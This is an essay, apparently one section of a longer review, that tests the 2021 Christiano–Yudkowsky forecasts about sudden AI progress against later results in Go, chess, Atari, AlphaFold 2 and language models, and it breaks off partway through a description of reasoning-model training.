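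Go players usually measure strength in stones, meaning the number of extra stones a weaker player needs at the start for an even game. DeepMind equated one amateur stone with 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning. Christiano took the earlier trend from a 2013 survey by Katja Grace for MIRI, which found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

Christiano first estimated the lead in stones. Go programs had reached about the fourth or fifth amateur dan (a strong club player) in 2012. About four years later, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra hardware. This put it barely ahead of the trend. But AlphaGo Zero gained about another eight stones, which left it seven to ten ahead. After subtracting three for computing power, Christiano suggested it was "maybe" six years ahead of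 schedule, and then said he would grant that it was about five years ahead of the nearest competition.

Two hours later he redid the calculation in Elo. He now estimated that the old rate of progress was closer to 200 points a year and that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. This made 3,200/200 = 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used during play and a bit more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine. He later added, without showing the arithmetic, that his overall best guess was probably ten years, "a lot bigger than 5".

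DeepMind's published ratings make it possible to see where the lead came from. The last column applies Christiano's rate of 200 points a year from 2012, before any corrections:

| Program | Elo rating | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Best commercial programs before AlphaGo | about 1,900 | 0 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 | 3 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | 3,739 | 5 |
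| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 4,858 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 11 |

More than half of the lead came after DeepMind beat Lee Sedol. This supports Christiano's description of a program that beat the best humans slightly early and then surpassed them by a huge margin. But he also admitted that he had understated how much of the gap was in reaching Lee Sedol's level.

The result depends on the assumed rate of progress and the starting point. If programs improve by a full stone a year, or 230 points, the uncorrected lead falls from 11 years to 9. But DeepMind tested a 2015 version of Crazy Stone, one of the two best commercial programs. If the 1,900 rating is for 2015 rather than 2012, the lead grows by three years.

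The hardware correction seems about right for the early versions. Running AlphaGo on 176 graphics chips instead of eight added about 250 points, roughly the one stone that Christiano allowed. The correction for self-play is harder to estimate. AlphaGo Zero's only opponents near its strength were other DeepMind programs, and a program can beat a close relative by exploiting weaknesses that other players don't share. Adding up the rating gains from several such victories exaggerates the total gain. Taken literally, a lead of 3,200 points means that the weaker program wins one game in a hundred million, which is too rare to check by playing games.

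A ten-year jump in AI research would matter a great deal, though it would still be too small to count in the AI Impacts survey. Christiano agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero had, "it would happen extremely fast".

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He wondered what the chess graph would look like if it were measured in pawn handicaps, and suspected that someone had chosen stones in hindsight. He also doubted that the earlier programs had played at fifth dan, except perhaps under special conditions such as fast games. He called going from there to the top professional rank in four years "a HELL of a leap".

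The figure of eight stones also surprised Yudkowsky, who would not have been shocked to learn that even perfect play couldn't beat Lee Sedol with a nine-stone handicap. This was partly a misunderstanding, because Christiano was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, not an actual handicap. Actual handicaps at the top level are much smaller. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won, which was impressive enough to make the news. Yudkowsky's instinct about handicaps was therefore reasonable, but it didn't affect the calculation. Christiano also hadn't picked the measure after the fact, because the graph predated AlphaGo.

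Both men doubted that Elo measures the same thing far above human level, and later research supported this doubt. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong open-source program descended from AlphaZero's method. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with no computer helping him during play. Under the Elo system, a rating gap of thousands of points would make that result practically impossible.

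Yudkowsky's more important objection was that he did not recall AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they aimed to beat professionals that year and win the world championship the next. He asked whether Christiano was on record predicting the result. Christiano went to search his old comments, and there is no mention in the log of him finding anything.

Christiano complained that DeepMind's marketing could always find an expert with a terrible forecast. The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years to beat a top player. Extrapolating from earlier progress would also have given too late a date. Lee Sedol's rating was about 3,500, and a program rated 1,900 in 2012 that gained 200 points a year would have reached that level in 2020. That is four years earlier than Coulom's estimate, but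 AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016.

I don't think Christiano can call that a success for extrapolation, but it is a much milder failure than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Yudkowsky said the win over a professional, Fan Hui, shocked him most, more than the match with Lee Sedol. By Christiano's figures, the program was closest to the old trend when it beat Fan Hui.

Yudkowsky also argued that programs had passed through the human range faster in Go than in chess, and he expected this to be part of a wider pattern. Christiano replied that going from strong amateur to best human had taken decades in both games. That is hard to reconcile with his own numbers for Go, by which programs had reached a strong amateur level in 2012, four years before the match with Lee Sedol. In chess, the program Belle became a US master in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The climb therefore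 took 14 years in chess and four in Go, a big difference even though the two starting levels are only roughly comparable.

### Why Go and not chess

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to how few people had been working on Go. Zen, the other leading program, was mostly the work of one programmer. A large laboratory can "pull an AlphaGo", he said, when it takes over from individuals. He would have wanted to know how progress depends on spending before predicting the size of the jump. He expected no such opportunity near AGI, because the AI industry would already have invested trillions of dollars by then. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

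Yudkowsky thought this argument relied on drawing the boundary around Go after the fact. Someone looking at the software industry in 2015 could as easily have said that companies were already investing billions in "Better Software". That would have been true, even though no other team of about 15 people with a big company's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He expected the decisive AI prototype to come from this kind of gap.

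Christiano answered that investment in better software had never been a reason to expect slow progress at Go in particular. To apply the lesson to AGI, Yudkowsky had to claim that few people would be working on the relevant problem, not just that somebody would have a cleverer idea. This seems to me the right way to state the disagreement, but it leaves open how anyone could identify the relevant problem beforehand.

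Chess is a useful comparison because many people had worked on it for decades and DeepMind applied almost the same algorithm to it as to Go. Christiano had asked whether neural networks produced a noticeable jump in the chess record. Yudkowsky guessed that they did, but he had no strong opinion and couldn't remember anyone saying the chess trend had been broken. Christiano posted the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list of computer ratings by year, but said it needed another data point to show the full effect.

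In a published 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points. Grace had found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was roughly one year ahead of the trend in chess, while AlphaGo Zero was perhaps ten years ahead in Go. When Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, the program gained about 90 points, or about two years of progress.

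These figures fit Christiano's account very well, but they may exaggerate the contrast. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, and even a perfect player could not get very far ahead of Stockfish.

Yudkowsky was also impressed by the later programs because DeepMind was aiming for generality, since people had long ago solved chess "to the point of being uninteresting". He thought AlphaGo Zero was a milder shock than AlphaGo, but that it marked the end of game programming as a whole. Stockfish contained decades of human work on openings, piece values and search tricks, and AlphaZero surpassed it without any of that. This appears as a gain of only 50 points on a graph of Elo against time, but the amount of human work needed to build a champion fell sharply.

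### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky posted a new paper, which he said was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" if its result held up. Weirui Ye and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Berkeley, had built EfficientZero, a version of MuZero modified to learn Atari games from very little experience. They tested it on a standard set of 26 games, with only 100,000 decisions allowed per game. Each decision lasts four video frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play.

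The test scores each game on a linear scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's performance is 100%. EfficientZero's mean score was 190% and its median was 116%, compared with 70% and 42% for SPR, the previous best program.

MuZero predicts rewards, values and good moves. These are only a few numbers per step, so it has little to learn from when experience is scarce. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next internal state, a list of at least several hundred numbers, with the state it computes from the next real screen. Beth Barnes said this seemed an obvious thing to try and that people had been discussing it in about 2018.

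Yudkowsky initially compared EfficientZero's 100,000 frames with MuZero's 200 million, a ratio of 2,000. The correct frame count gives a ratio of 500, and MuZero had also reached higher scores with its additional frames. Yudkowsky therefore asked how many frames MuZero would need to match EfficientZero's result. He thought they could learn very little from the 2.8-fold rise in score, just as a percentage fall in loss would not show how far GPT-3 was ahead of GPT-2. The independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated from a graph that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much data. Yudkowsky emailed the paper's first author and learned that the team had not measured MuZero's data requirement because the runs were too expensive.

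Christiano guessed that the previous year's methods had been a fourfold improvement on those of the year before, and that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on them. A further fourfold improvement did not trouble him. He also pointed out that MuZero had never held the record on this test. SPR, from a much smaller academic group, had done better by learning to predict more about each screen. Combining SPR's predictions with MuZero's search was an obvious next step, and mainly required the tedious work of rebuilding MuZero.

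Christiano said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard to learn from so little data and failed. In that case, he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. Ngo asked why DeepMind would neglect the problem when it believed both Atari and efficient learning were on the path to AGI. Christiano thought that once programs were far above human level at Atari, people there naturally began to ask why they were still working on it.

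A friend of Barnes at DeepMind said that researchers there had tried the idea before they were concerned with data, found that it didn't help, and ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published a paper that same week on a very similar method, which it tested mostly on harder environments.

Karnofsky was puzzled that the argument had continued after the improvement was estimated at fourfold. He had assumed that Yudkowsky was talking about an improvement of at least tenfold, and perhaps a hundredfold. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, since he had at first thought so too. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was "standard software improvement speed". On 26 November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point".

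Yudkowsky added that he would expect to see this most of the time. Even in a world of sudden jumps, nearly every week looks ordinary, so Christiano would collect small wins steadily and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. If Yudkowsky gives each exciting result a 20% chance of being a real jump and Christiano gives it 10%, a dull outcome favours Christiano by a factor of 1.125 (0.9/0.8) and a real jump favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. It takes about six dull outcomes to cancel one jump. Christiano accepted that a single case meant little, but thought he should get credit each time exciting news turned out to be boring, if that kept happening.

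The exchange also led Yudkowsky to describe more precisely the kind of breakthrough he feared. It might look like a 20% improvement on existing measures while making an essential step work for the first time. He pictured someone adding a missing gear, after which things start to accumulate, perhaps slowly at first. He contrasted this with turning up a dial by 50% and getting 50% faster progress. If breakthroughs happen the way he described, the number of frames EfficientZero saved would not be strong evidence for his view.

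Christiano agreed that he was relying on transformative AI coming from mainstream research. He thought work on learning Atari games from little data was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero proved crucial to making robots work.

### Learning games from little data since 2021

EfficientZero now looks like the biggest step so far on its own test, at least in average score:

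| Program | Year | Average score, with a human tester at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 190% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% |

The average rose by a factor of 2.7 in one year and then by less than 1.3 over the next three. Yudkowsky was right to notice the paper, even if he concluded too much from it. The BBF result counts against the view that planning was the key, because Max Schwarzer and colleagues achieved it with a larger network and careful training, without tree search.

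DeepMind produced a more dramatic result in 2022, measured in the unit that Yudkowsky had asked for. In 2020 its Agent57 program had become the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, taking about 80 billion frames on the slowest one. Steven Kapturowski and colleagues modified it to do the same in 390 million, about 200 times fewer. That is roughly an eightfold improvement per year, well above the rate that Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed was ordinary. Christiano could reply that Agent57's designers had not been trying to save data, so there was plenty of waste to remove. He gave the same explanation for Go, and it seems plausible here too.

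In September, Cotra had suggested a harder test, in which a model that had learned how to learn video games would pick up an unfamiliar one within a couple of hours of play. She said she would count this as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. EfficientZero does not qualify, since it learns each game from scratch. DeepMind's AdA, from 2023, comes closer. After training on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, it could learn new ones within minutes, about as fast as people. However, the new tasks came from the same simulated world, so this was far from being able to learn any video game.

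The methods have had some uses outside games. In 2022 DeepMind reported that MuZero had cut the data needed to stream a set of YouTube videos by about 4% on average, and the company later built its mathematics system AlphaProof on AlphaZero. Christiano said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero became a standard part of robotics, and so far it has not. Robotics developers have relied much more on human demonstrations, large pretrained models and huge amounts of simulated practice.

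## AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky's other favourite example from DeepMind was AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said it had shocked everyone in the field, even though the first AlphaFold had already done so two years earlier. It tests his view better than Go does in one respect, because many laboratories had worked on protein structure for decades and biologists badly wanted the answers.

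### The CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but finding the shape is slow. Hassabis and Manyika (2024), in *AI will help us understand very fabric of reality*, write that a single structure can take a graduate student an entire PhD, and that biologists had found about 170,000 structures by experiment over several decades. Predicting the shape from the sequence is hard because an average protein could fold in more ways than there are atoms in the universe.

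Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, or expect to find soon. Because nobody can tune a method to the answers, CASP is a more trustworthy test than most AI benchmarks.

The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate what percentage of the amino acids fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 45% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and 95% within 8, the score is 75. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a prediction that scores about 90 to be roughly as good as an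 experimental result.

The hardest category, free modelling, covers proteins that don't resemble any with a known structure. For a decade, the best group's median score there wandered between about 30 and 50. Then DeepMind entered. CASP also ranks groups by adding up z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a group is above the average on each protein. *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives the totals for free modelling in 2018, and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the overall totals for 2020:

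| Contest | Best group in free modelling | Median GDT score | Summed z-score, against second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | An academic group | about 40 | – |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | 58.9 | 52.8 against 36.6 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87.0 | 244.0 against 92.1 |

In 2018 the competition was still fairly close. The next two groups had median scores above 52, and *VHH Structural Modelling Approaches* notes that Zhang's group won the category for proteins that do resemble known ones. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 was far ahead. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold 2's median GDT score across all the proteins was 92.4.

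AlphaFold 2 was about a year ahead of the trend if the trend includes DeepMind's first AlphaFold, and three or four years ahead if it doesn't. The best score in free modelling rose by about 19 points between 2016 and 2018, and at that rate it would have reached 87 about a year after AlphaFold 2 did. Without DeepMind, the best score in 2018 would have been 52.5, a gain of about 12.5 points in two years, and at that rate the field would have reached 87 in about 2024. These estimates are rough, partly because points near the top of the scale are harder to gain.

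After the 2018 contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who worked on the problem, wrote that if progress kept up its new pace, the problem would be more or less solved within two more contests, or by 2022. It took only one. Yudkowsky was right that AlphaFold 2 broke the trend, but the break was smaller than the roughly ten years Christiano allowed for AlphaGo Zero, and it came in a field where far more people had been working than in Go.

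### Old and new parts

By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to use evidence from evolution instead of simulating the physics of folding. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may stop the protein working unless the other also changes to fit. Such pairs therefore tend to change together over millions of years, and a program can find them by lining up versions of the protein from many species.

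The first AlphaFold used a neural network to turn these patterns into probable distances between amino acids, and then adjusted a model of the chain to fit them. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* describes each version of AlphaFold as having its own architecture, so the second was not just a larger copy of the first. AlphaFold 2 works roughly like this:

1. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table. It can also use the known shapes of similar proteins as templates.
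2. It sets up a second table, with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein.
3. A network called the Evoformer passes information back and forth between the two tables through 48 blocks of layers. It considers amino acids in threes, because the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.
4. A structure module treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves them into place. The pieces can temporarily come apart from the chain, which makes it easier to adjust every part at once.
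5. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

Many of AlphaFold 2's parts had precedents. Other groups already used aligned sequences and templates. The attention layers came from transformers, and the training task of filling in hidden parts of the input came from the language model BERT. DeepMind also trained the network on its own most confident predictions, a method from image recognition. AlQuraishi had already published a network that went straight from a sequence to a 3D shape. The Evoformer's way of exchanging information and the structure module's geometric form of attention were new. When Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time, accuracy usually fell by only a few points, so no single idea explains the jump in accuracy.

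This fits Yudkowsky's account of AlphaFold 2. He thought people could find precedents for its many pieces around the field, but that "Deepmind alone actually knows how to combine that stuff". AlphaFold 2 gives much less support to his idea of a compact core, since it combined a dozen or so useful ideas to do one job. It also depends heavily on data, and its accuracy drops a lot when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. In 2022 Yudkowsky said AlphaFold 2 had solved a problem that people once doubted even a superintelligence could solve. A commenter objected that the problem wasn't entirely solved, because the related sequences make it easier.

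DeepMind's computing power doesn't seem to explain the result either, though *VHH Structural Modelling Approaches* partly credits it. The final training run used 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about 11 days, which would have cost an outsider around $34,000 at list prices. The preceding experiments must have cost far more, but a good university laboratory could have afforded the final run if it had known what to train.

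DeepMind put more people on the problem. Yudkowsky guessed that it had used perhaps 20 deep learning researchers where earlier efforts had one to three less impressive ones. Christiano predicted that DeepMind's effort would turn out to be large compared with those of the other entrants. The paper has 34 authors, so he was probably right about any single rival, but the 2020 contest had 146 entries, and the field as a whole was much larger than DeepMind's team. Christiano accepted that AlphaFold 2 was evidence against his view, but not much.

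### RoseTTAFold and the length of the lead

CASP announced the results on 30 November 2020, and DeepMind outlined its method at the conference that week. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, began trying similar ideas. By June 2021 Minkyung Baek, Baker and colleagues had built RoseTTAFold. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but more accurate than every other entry in the 2020 contest. The two groups published their papers on the same day in July 2021, and both released their code.

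When Christiano brought up the open-source version in September, Yudkowsky answered that "it is enormously easier to do what's already been done". He believed, correctly, that its builders had known roughly what DeepMind did. A strong university group took about seven months to come close to AlphaFold 2 with RoseTTAFold, after learning that such a system was possible and hearing how it worked. This doesn't show how long the group would have taken without DeepMind, and there was no way to find out once the code was public.

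Something similar happened with AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind published the method but at first did not release the code. The start-up Chai Discovery released a model with similar accuracy that September, and a group at MIT released another, Boltz-1, in November.

These short leads depended on DeepMind publishing its methods. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that DeepMind's parent set up in 2021, announced a more accurate successor in February 2026 without explaining how it worked. Seven months would also be plenty of time for an AI that could improve itself in weeks, so how quickly others caught up is reassuring only to people who already expect takeoff to last longer than seven months.

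### What it was worth

On the first night, Christiano argued that if a strange prototype could suddenly end the world, there should be precedents for prototypes going straight from doing nothing to having an impact. Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 counted, or whether Christiano would reject it because it hadn't doubled world output. Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for. He guessed that its value was "pretty small" and suggested trying to quantify it.

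Yudkowsky thought AlphaFold 2 had crossed a threshold because, unlike its predecessor, it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. But he said that neither system had much effect outside the laboratory, because the delays out there were "bureaucratic time", as in his vaccine example.

They never did the calculation, but a rough one is possible. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, estimates that determining one by experiment costs about $100,000 on average. Researchers add around 14,000 a year, at a total cost of about $1.4 billion. If AlphaFold 2 made this work just 10% more productive, it would be worth $140 million a year, or $700 million over five years. If its 34 authors each spent three years on it at a cost of $500,000 a year, their work cost $51 million. On these assumptions, the benefit is about 14 times the cost, slightly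 more than the factor of ten that Christiano had said wouldn't surprise him.

Christiano also gave a stricter test on 22 September. He would count it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view if a DeepMind demonstration created value worth ten times the cost of the company's research, or perhaps even just equal to the cost of all its research to date, if the accounting was careful. DeepMind had spent roughly $3 billion by the end of 2020. Nobody has shown that AlphaFold 2 produced benefits on that scale, though the value of basic research is hard to measure.

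### Use by biologists

Biologists adopted AlphaFold 2 quickly. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predictions in July 2021, and Singularity University's *The Singularity Monthly* puts the number of proteins modelled at over 200 million. That is more than a thousand times as many as experimenters had ever managed. By late 2025 DeepMind counted over three million users, and the AlphaFold 2 paper had about 40,000 citations. Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

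AlphaFold has also led to discoveries. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used it to search for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted that Tmem81, a little-studied protein, joins two others on the surface of the sperm. The researchers then showed that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 are infertile.

The best evidence on research output comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. In 2025 it reported that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that clinical papers were about twice as likely to cite their work. Some of this difference may arise because productive laboratories tend to adopt new tools early. But even if AlphaFold 2 caused only a quarter of the 40% increase, that would match the 10% assumed above.

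The same finding complicates Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaFold 2 would replace other methods. So far AlphaFold 2 has mostly helped experimenters do more experiments, partly because a good prediction makes X-ray data much easier to interpret. In 2023, Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data and found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts it had marked as most reliable. They concluded that predictions speed up experiments but don't replace them.

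In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli describes protein folding as one of science's "root node" bottlenecks, meaning that solving it allows progress on many other problems. Kohli leads DeepMind's scientific work and so is not neutral, but the number of AlphaFold users supports the description. The open question is how much time and money those problems still take once a protein's shape is known.

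### Drugs and the role of regulation

Drug discovery still takes a great deal of work. The chemist Derek Lowe argued in 2022 that AlphaFold wouldn't revolutionise it, because projects are rarely held up by not knowing a protein's shape. The predictions seem good enough to be useful early in drug discovery, though. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues searched huge libraries of molecules for ones that would bind to two proteins found in the brain. They found about as many using AlphaFold 2's predicted shapes as using experimental ones.

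Isomorphic Labs has had trouble getting drugs to patients. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it $82.5 million up front, enough to cover the rough cost of AlphaFold 2 given above. A year later Hassabis, who runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic, expected Isomorphic's first drugs to be in human trials by the end of 2025. By January 2026 he had moved the date to the end of 2026. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's critical essay *What Was AlphaFold?* reports that Google has since split up the AlphaFold team and sent some of its members to Isomorphic.

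Other AI-designed drugs are further along. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which treats a fatal lung disease, had encouraging results in a trial of 71 patients in 2025. But Insilico found the drug mainly with its own software for choosing targets and designing molecules, so the results are weak evidence about AlphaFold.

Yudkowsky would blame regulation for the delay, and Moderna's Covid vaccine is a good example of his. Moderna settled on the design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the United States authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Shulman replied in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that drugs are among the most heavily regulated products, but that regulators had put up no barriers to using AI to design them.

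Neither of them mentioned the main problem, which is that nobody can reliably predict what a drug will do in the body. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, usually because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. Regulators add cost and delay, but without them companies would still need trials to find out which drugs were safe and effective. Moderna spent most of its 11 months testing the vaccine, including in a trial with 30,000 volunteers.

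AlphaFold 2 was therefore a jump in capability, followed by a fast but moderate improvement in biological research and no visible jump in medicine or the economy. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that technical progress leads unevenly to impact. But if ignorance of biology causes much of the delay, AI can shorten the delay without changes in the law. Each improvement in predicting which drugs will fail would prevent some wasted trials, so the benefits could still arrive in many steps, as Christiano expected.

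## GPT-3 and the language models that followed

Unlike AlphaFold 2, which does one job extremely well, GPT-3 did many jobs badly, so the argument about it turned directly to whether general intelligence has a core. On 21 September, Christiano said that GPT-3 clearly had some kind of "doesn't really get what's going on" energy. He expected this to go away well before anything drastic happened, leaving a model something like a rather dim person. Yudkowsky also expected it to go away, but only after a big architectural innovation. Christiano thought more layers would be enough, perhaps with a new training objective, because he considered the usual one (predicting the next fragment of text) too noisy.

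### Deep and shallow generality

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3's generality was shallow. It had learned a huge number of patterns and could recombine them, so it sounded competent about anything people had written about at length. A system with deep generality could discard the assumptions behind its earlier answers, work out which questions to ask, and invent new ways to represent them, even in fields without a billion training examples. He gave Ngo this description on 4 October and said he hoped the description was too useless to AI developers to be dangerous.

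Ngo had asked how strongly GPT-3's abilities counted as evidence for Christiano. Yudkowsky called them some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, which seemed close to Christiano's, since Amodei had come nearest to predicting GPT-3. They didn't persuade him that a GPT with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, trained on 10¹³ samples, would match a human. (Cotra's biological anchors method produces figures of this sort.)

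Nobody has run that experiment. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ fragments of text, more than Yudkowsky's figure. But it has 6.7 × 10¹¹ parameters, about 1/450 of the number he had in mind.

Ngo then looked for something a language model could do that would count against Yudkowsky's view. He imagined a later GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether it would make new arguments or repeat ones it had read on the internet. Ngo chose the second, since he wasn't sure that most professors had ever come up with a new argument either. Yudkowsky replied that such a model could manage the debate and still be unable to do science, or to invent a hand axe when nobody had ever seen one.

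This is a demanding standard, but language models have since produced original work in mathematics, including proofs of previously unproved theorems. It's harder to say whether this took deep generality. Yudkowsky had asked himself that day which headlines would surprise him. He was pretty sure GPT-4 wouldn't write correct scientific papers, and thought much the same of a GPT-5 that simply had more layers. But he couldn't absolutely rule out that within five years someone would build a skilled scientist from shallow parts, by having it think "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". He considered this unlikely, but AI systems now do mathematics in roughly this way.

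### Five possible innovations

The term "big architectural innovation" is vague, so Yudkowsky offered to grade any five changes Christiano could name. He wouldn't name any himself because he didn't want to help anyone find the important ones.

| Christiano's suggestion | Yudkowsky's verdict in 2021 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Replace attention with a database lookup over a much longer text | Borderline, but big if the text a model can use grows a hundredfold | It grew several hundredfold, mostly with ordinary attention |
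| Layers that solve an optimisation problem or simulate an equation | Big | Researchers have tried it, but no leading open model relies on it |
| Reuse results from one stretch of text in the next, and share parameters between layers | Not large, since an earlier design already did the first part | Some open models mix attention with layers that carry a summary forward |
| Random internal choices trained by reinforcement learning | Sounds large | Reasoning models do something similar |
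| Mixture of experts | Tempted to call it small | Most of the largest open models use it |

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each fragment of text draw on all the earlier ones. GPT-3 could use 2,048 fragments at a time, or about 1,500 words. In November 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 could use 200,000, about 98 times as many, and three months later Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could use a million. This was a big change by Yudkowsky's standard, but engineers achieved much of it by computing the same attention more efficiently and spreading the work over more chips. The longer limit allowed models to read whole books and large programs, but it didn't by itself make them much cleverer.

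In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each fragment of text. This lets the model have far more parameters without much more computation. Google built one with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026, has about as many but uses only about 49 billion of them for each fragment.

Christiano pointed out that, by these definitions, big changes arrived more than once a year. Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to find a big change to try and much harder to find one that works. Big changes usually bring small improvements, he said, and "that's why dinosaurs didn't foom". This is reasonable, but it means that knowing the size of a change to a model's design is little help in predicting whether the change will matter. He also worried that some weird trick would work better than he expected and give GPT-5 the new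 ability he thought it needed. His forecast could therefore be consistent with almost any innovation that turned out to be important.

The models of 2022 and 2023 supported Christiano's view. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a model trained on people's ratings of its answers, using a method Christiano had helped to develop. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 86% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 44% for GPT-3, and had lost much of the "doesn't really get what's going on" quality. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's design, but outsiders generally believe it was a transformer with a mixture of experts, which Yudkowsky had been inclined to call a small change. He could still say that GPT-4 was shallow, but he had expected even the appearance of not understanding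 to last until a bigger change came along.

### LSTMs and transformers

The obvious example of a large change was the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Older networks called LSTMs read text one fragment at a time and store what they have read in a memory of fixed size. Christiano thought that a well-tuned LSTM needed only about three times as much computing power as a transformer to predict text equally well. Yudkowsky doubted this and suspected that the older methods would have stopped improving at the scale of GPT-1.

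Later that week, Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked whether transformers would have exceeded that threshold in 2017. Christiano looked up the original paper, which compared systems on translation, and found a computing advantage of about 100 times for English to German and 10 times for English to French. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view, but he still expected such large gains to become rarer as the field grew.

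Yudkowsky advised him to check the figure before conceding anything. A LessWrong reader later checked it and got results ranging from no advantage to an advantage of more than 300 times, depending on the method of calculation. The figure of 100 is therefore not very reliable.

In a 2020 OpenAI study, LSTMs predicted text about as well as transformers near the start of a passage, but stopped improving after about a hundred tokens. One commenter concluded that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a giant LSTM, seen it fail, and given up on scaling. Christiano answered that nobody can observe what researchers would have done instead. Researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs by 2017, and he described the transformer as what remained after someone removed the LSTM.

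He also made a more general argument about when a new design can cause a sudden leap. Suppose the old methods stop improving at 10²⁵ operations but researchers have enough computing power for 10³⁰. Whoever finds a design that keeps improving can immediately scale it up 100,000 times, and Christiano agreed that this would give a hard takeoff. But LSTMs had run into trouble at about the scale people were then using, so transformers had no such reserve of computing power to use. This seems to me the best explanation of why the transformer changed the field but had no sudden effect on the wider world.

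LSTMs have had a modest comeback too. In 2024 their co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter and his colleagues published an improved version that did about as well as transformers of similar size. So the transformer may not have been the only route to today's models, although the improved LSTM borrows a good deal from it.

### Learning to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek matched it in January 2025 and published its method. The simplest version, R1-Zero, learns as follows:

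1. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question.
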